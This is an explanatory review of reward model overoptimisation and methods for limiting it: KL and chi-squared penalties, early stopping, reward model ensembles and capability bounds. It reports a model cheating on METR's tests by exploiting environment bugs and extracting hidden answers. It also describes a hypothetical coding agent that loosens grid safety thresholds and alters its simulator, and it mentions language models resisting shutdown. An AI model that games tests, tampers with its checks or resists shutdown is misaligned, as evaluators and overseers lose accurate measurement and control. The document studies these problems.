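A reward model that is accurate on a benchmark may be less accurate during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often a reward model ranks pairs of outputs in the same order as the true reward, and notes that the result depends on which pairs are used. In training, the reward model scores the current policy's outputs, which may differ greatly from those in the benchmark. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give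 high scores to answers containing apologies. This error would hardly lower the model's measured accuracy if few of the test pairs contained an apology.

Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be a worse source of rewards. They compared judges that gave a verdict directly with judges that reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model about held-out stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Across all eight, the direct judges' policies led by an average of 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. In a separate experiment with one reasoning judge, the version from step 250 of its training (79.2% accuracy) was a better source of rewards than the version from step 300 (82.3%).

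This shows that ranking judges by their accuracy on stories written by people can give the wrong order when the judges will score stories written by a changing policy. It doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

Wang's results are more encouraging. Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less badly, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and how far their acceptance of wrong answers eventually rose towards 100%. Wang measured AUC on answers the policies gave before training, instead of on people's writing, which may be why it was more informative. But the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and AUC did not clearly predict how soon a judge would be fooled. Two judges with nearly the same AUC for the larger policy, 0.697 and 0.702, ended up accepting 91% and 99% of its wrong answers.

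A designer should therefore probably measure the reward model's accuracy on her own policy's outputs, and treat low accuracy as a reason not to start optimising. She can't work out how much optimisation is safe from high accuracy alone.

### How good is the gold score?

All of these experiments also depend on the gold score, which is itself usually a proxy. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

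A gold model can also share the proxy's mistakes. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge came from the same model family as the judges that did better by its ratings, and like them it gave its verdicts directly. When they had a different but related model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the direct judge's policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. If the gold judge doesn't penalise repetition, its ratings won't fall when the policy becomes repetitive.

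Even an accurate average can hide a failure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated robots whose task success rate rises while one particular failure also becomes more common, so watching for a fall in the success rate would not reveal the problem.

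### A test score that changed its meaning

The same difficulty now affects tests of what AI models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

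In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

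| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule depends on a different assumption. Counting the attempts as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes finding a hidden answer shows the same ability as doing the work. Discarding them assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

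For a model that rarely cheats, the three rules give nearly the same answer, so the choice between them matters little. METR's tasks could therefore measure earlier models reasonably well but not this one. METR does not suggest that OpenAI trained the model on these tasks, so a score can apparently leave its domain of validity even if nobody has optimised it.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

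## Can an optimiser be kept where the proxy is valid?

A reward designer knows which outputs she has checked but rarely knows where her proxy stops working. Most methods for controlling an optimiser are designed to keep it near the checked outputs or to stop it before it has gone too far. Each method is in effect meant to give the proxy a known domain of validity, and works only if the designer knows something about the proxy's errors.

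### Penalising distance from the reference policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. The training then maximises

average proxy score − w × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where w is a weight that the developers choose. The policy that maximises this total produces each output with a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(P/w), where P is the output's proxy score. A large w keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small w lets it chase high scores.

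The earlier example with three possible answers shows how much depends on w. The good, mediocre and bad answers have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

| Penalty weight w | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.86 |
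| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A penalty weight of about 0.04 is best here, but a designer could work that out only from the true acceptabilities. The penalty lets her limit optimisation but doesn't determine what the limit should be. She also cannot copy a safe KL divergence from another project, because harmless changes also add to KL divergence and the peak depends on the training method.

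A cautious penalty weight can also limit how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies against small reward models and, like Gao and colleagues, used a much larger one to provide the gold score. They mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 was enough to stop the gold score from falling, but it left the policy with a significantly lower score than it could have reached.

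### A bound based on correlation

A designer would be better off with a penalty whose size she could calculate from something measurable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive such a penalty from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how people choose proxies. A designer imagines some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a quantity that tracks her goal within it. They therefore call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is some r above zero over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy can still be very inaccurate for behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces.

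One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy trained only on speed learns to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars waiting to join never move.

Their theorem uses the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², another measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. To calculate it, divide each output's new probability by its old one, average these ratios over the new policy's outputs, and subtract 1. The theorem is that

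(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in P)/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where V is the true reward, P is the proxy, and σ_V and σ_P are their standard deviations under the reference policy. Both gains are measured from the reference policy.

The proof splits the proxy into a linear function of the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. If we measure the proxy in standard deviations, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

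In the example with three answers, r is 0.88, σ_P is 0.070 and σ_V is 0.156. Consider a policy that replaces all the mediocre answers with good ones, so that it writes 98% good answers and 2% bad ones. Its χ² is

0.98²/0.49 + 0.02²/0.02 − 1 = 0.98.

The average proxy score rises by 0.97 standard deviations, from 0.552 to 0.620. The true reward must therefore rise by at least (0.97 − 0.47)/0.88 = 0.57 standard deviations, which is 0.09 points of acceptability.

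| Policy | χ² | Change in acceptability implied by the bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% good, 2% bad | 0.98 | At least +0.09 | +0.15 |
| 95% good, 5% bad | 0.97 | At least +0.09 | +0.13 |
| 100% bad | 49 | No worse than −0.37 | −0.34 |

A designer who knew r but not the true value of each answer could look for the policy with the highest guaranteed gain. Here that is the policy in the middle row, with an average acceptability of 0.87. This is only slightly better than the best result with a KL penalty, but the designer would not have to guess the weight, because the theorem sets it at σ_P√(1 − r²).

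To know r, she needs the true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's outputs. If experts assess 100 answers for her, there is a 13% chance that none of them is bad. She would then see only good and mediocre answers, which the proxy ranks correctly, and calculate a correlation of exactly 1. The penalty would disappear from the formula, and the optimiser would choose the bad answer every time. An estimate of r is least reliable when rare outputs cause most of the error, which is also when the penalty matters most.

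### Why chi-squared can work where KL does not

If a policy makes a rare output a thousand times as common as before, that output enters the average in the KL divergence as log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the average in the χ² divergence as 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues' example of heavy-tailed errors shows what difference this makes. The policy in it made outputs with enormous errors 10 trillion times as common, yet its KL divergence was only 0.0003. Its χ² divergence is about 100 million. Since no policy can raise the average proxy score by more than √χ² standard deviations, a policy can't make a large proxy gain while its χ² stays small. (If the errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, the correlation isn't defined and the theorem doesn't apply.)

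Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the policies' choices in each situation, but small differences in choices can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the choices alone can't guarantee an improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one question, but they can differ for a system that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

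They tested these penalties in five environments. In the chatbot environment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the last environment, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
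|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on choices | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | Same as on choices | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | Not tried | 8.5 |

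Every penalty prevented the disaster in the top row. Comparing situations as well as choices made a large difference for glucose and tomatoes. The evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker. For the chatbot, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. For the pandemic, the best penalised result, −10.2, came from a KL penalty on situations.

These results also use the penalty strength that gave each method the best true reward, which a designer could not choose without measuring the true reward. This is less of a problem for χ² penalties on occupancy, which tended to work across a wider range of strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to estimate the divergence by training another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so the theorem's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

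### The cost of staying close

The main drawback of these methods is that they can miss much of the available improvement, as they did in the pandemic simulation. There, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.7, against −12.3 for the reference policy. The best penalised policy closed only about a fifth of this gap, compared with more than four-fifths for traffic and glucose.

A χ² penalty tends to keep a weak reference policy weak, because it applies to rare good outputs as well as rare bad ones. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and training could raise this to half of all attempts. The new policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy would be about 250,000, although its KL divergence would be only about 6. With a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward, the proxy score would have to rise by about 218 standard deviations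 before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. If the reference policy never solves the problem, the theorem does not cover the new policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way will be close to the best possible if the reference policy already is. They also construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy is guaranteed to produce a gain. In such cases, a designer who insists on the guarantee will keep the reference policy.

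### Stopping when the path turns

A designer can also keep the reward unchanged and stop optimising it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to work out when she should stop.

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which makes it a point in a high-dimensional space. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward rises at a constant rate in a fixed direction through this solid, and the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree.

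Suppose, in two dimensions, that the proxy rises fastest to the east and the true reward rises fastest 40° north of east. An optimiser that walks east gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.77 units of true reward per metre. Then it reaches a wall that runs 60° south of east. It can now increase the proxy fastest by sliding along the wall, where each metre gains 0.5 units of proxy and loses 0.17 units of true reward. The proxy is as accurate as before, since its angle to the true reward hasn't changed, but the wall blocks every direction that would improve both.

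The true reward falls along the wall because the wall turns the optimiser by more than 50° (90° − θ). Beyond that angle, the proxy's gain per metre is less than sin θ, or 0.64. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ (times the proxy's own rate of increase, which is 1 here).

The rule also works in Neth's world of happiness and beauty, where θ is 45°. An optimiser that starts with 3 units of each raises happiness until it reaches the cost limit, at a total of 6.58. Going further would gain only 0.55 units of happiness per unit of distance, below sin 45° (0.71), so the rule stops it there, at the highest total on its path.

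The rule is based on the worst possible direction for the true reward. If the true reward had risen fastest 40° *south* of east, sliding along the wall would have gained 0.94 units per metre. The designer knows only the size of the angle, so she has to stop in both cases.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated transitions between states. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That share depends on the mix of proxies and environments, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. But it shows that a rise followed by a fall is common even without human raters or neural networks.

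With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented all of these falls. However, it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, and the loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

The designer must also know an upper limit for the angle θ. If her limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. They acknowledge that estimating occupancy measures in large environments may take a lot of computation and be imprecise. This would be even harder for a language model, which can encounter a vast number of situations.

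### Using several reward models

The methods so far treat every unusual output as suspect, but the reward for an unusual output may be trustworthy if several reward models agree on it. *Ensemble* methods use disagreements between reward models to try to find the boundary of the domain where the proxy is valid.

Coste and colleagues usually trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five (*worst-case optimisation*), or the average minus a multiple of the variance (*uncertainty-weighted optimisation*).

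Suppose an answer is worth 5, and four of the five models give it 5 but the other gives it 9. The average is 5.8, which keeps a fifth of that model's overestimate. Taking the lowest score gives 5, and subtracting half the variance of 2.56 from the average gives about 4.5, so both of these methods remove the overestimate.

When Coste and colleagues kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither of these cautious methods showed any overoptimisation by the gold score, even with the mislabelled data, but averaging showed some with that data. Compared with a single reward model, all three methods improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with mislabelled ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed,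 removed the rest with no notable loss of performance.

An ensemble can require a lot of computing resources because each model is a whole network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this requirement by using a single network with three separate scoring layers. In a test with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, the gold score fell less with this method than with ordinary training.

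Neither design can detect an error that all the scores share. If all five models give 9 to an answer worth 5, the average and the minimum are both 9 and the variance is zero. Coste and colleagues note that worst-case optimisation works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

Under selection, errors that models share matter far more than errors they make independently. Suppose that each of five models overrates 10% of answers, independently of the others. All five will overrate only one answer in 100,000, so a batch of 12,500 answers has about a 12% chance of containing one. Now suppose that all five also overrate the same 1% of answers. The same batch will contain about 125 of these, and the optimiser can pick any of them.

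Reward models trained on the same data from the same base model are likely to share some errors. Coste and colleagues' experiment can't measure the damage from mistakes that human raters make consistently, because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results. A designer who relies on an ensemble therefore has to know that its members fail in different cases. Neth makes a similar point about any set of proxies, which can all miss the same feature if nobody can measure it.

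### Changing the proxy, or stopping when things get worse

Perhaps no single proxy needs to be valid everywhere. A designer could use one while it works and then replace it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made this precise in a model where features compete for resources. At each point, the designer finds the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity (extra value per unit of resources) and gives the system a proxy that covers only these two and holds all the others fixed. The system moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one, and the designer updates the proxy as the sensitivities change. If the model's compactness condition holds, the world ends up in the best possible state.

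In their example of a recommendation site, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Revenue is one of the most sensitive features, and diversity one of the least. Trading diversity for revenue until both reach 5 raises the total from 16 to 18. Trading well-being for quality in the same way then raises it to 20, the highest total possible. Strictly, the designer would alternate between the two trades in small steps. With a fixed proxy of revenue and quality, the total had ended at 14.1.

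But to change the proxy correctly, the designers would have to measure diversity and well-being, which they had left out as too hard to measure, and know how much each contributes to the total. Neth objects that if they could do this, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. They would also have to hold the other features fixed, which is hard if they can't measure them.

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy he calls "chill optimization". The designer optimises the best proxy she has until the true objective starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy. She only has to know whether the true objective is rising or falling, not how much each feature matters. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, though laws and institutions may keep a failing target in place.

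It can be hard to tell even whether a policy is getting better or worse. Suppose a team has judges compare 400 pairs of answers, each with one answer from this week's policy and one from last week's. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so if the judges prefer the new answers 47% of the time, the team can't tell whether the policy has got worse. A slow decline could continue unnoticed for weeks. The team can reduce this problem by also comparing each policy with a much older one, but not if the judges prefer the worse answers.

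The strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the true objective may fall from the first step. Neth also points out that applying it to an AI system assumes the system will let people switch it off. He cites some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth thinks these difficulties create a dilemma for anyone applying decision theory, which recommends choosing the action with the highest expected utility. A *broad* utility function includes everything that matters, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. A *narrow* one, such as profit, is easy to calculate, but maximising it will eventually do harm under the conditions he describes.

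Decision theory doesn't require anyone to write down a utility function. Its representation theorems show that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C, already acts as if she were maximising one. Neth argues that this gives her very little guidance. An AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone, because the axioms don't restrict what it values.

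The dilemma is serious for a designer who intends to maximise a function without limit, but less so for one who will maximise a narrow function only for a while or only near a reference policy. If the second designer does know something about the function's domain of validity, she is in much the same position as a physicist with a frictionless model.

### Limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify if she did not limit the optimiser. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system produced them.

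Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could therefore raise its score by loosening the thresholds and altering the simulator, which would create a serious risk of a large blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any code change accepted.

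Marklund and colleagues call an expected result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s, which lies between the expected results of two policies. The first policy is chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes, and is usually useless but harmless. The second is that of a highly capable agent maximising a randomly chosen reward, which would rearrange the world in ways that are probably much worse.

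They then prove that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if it contains at least

d(s, b)/p

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is roughly the value of maximising a random reward (plus half its standard deviation), and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The function d is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b:

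d(s, b) = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

The division by p accounts for the possibility that a specified safe outcome is unattainable. The agent would then need another, so the designer has to specify about 1/p safe outcomes.

If s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p is one in a million, then d is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million choices, which is laborious but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, with terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

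The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. It also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of how good it is. Most importantly, it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one outcome is bad learns nothing about any other. Real reward models, by contrast, are useful because similar outcomes tend to have similar values.

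Marklund and colleagues try to relax this last assumption by grouping outcomes so that rewards are identical within each group and independent between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. This is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always find *some* way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, even if most particular ways were unavailable. If p is close to 1 for a group like that, the lower bound in the example above shrinks from 4 million bits to about 4 bits. A bound this low would no longer show that specifying a safe proxy is impractical, though it wouldn't show that the proxy is safe either.

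Marklund and colleagues' other main result is more hopeful. They prove that even if the designer can communicate only a little information about what she wants, there is still a proxy she can communicate and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better than the best uninformed policy. They limit the pressure with a KL penalty, as language model developers do, and use the best uninformed policies as the reference. The only further condition is that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

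This supports the idea that a poor proxy can be useful to a weak optimiser. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not that every proxy has a safe level. A proxy that is misleading about familiar outputs, for example, can do harm from the first step. The theorem also doesn't give the designer a way to find the right level, or show that the improvement will be large.

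Marklund and colleagues recognise that limiting a system's capability also limits what it can achieve, and suggest that the system should keep learning what people want while it acts. The designer could correct it as she sees what it does, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their lower bound assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't cover such a system. The designer would no longer need to foresee every outcome, but people would still have to judge new outcomes correctly, and soon enough for their corrections to matter.
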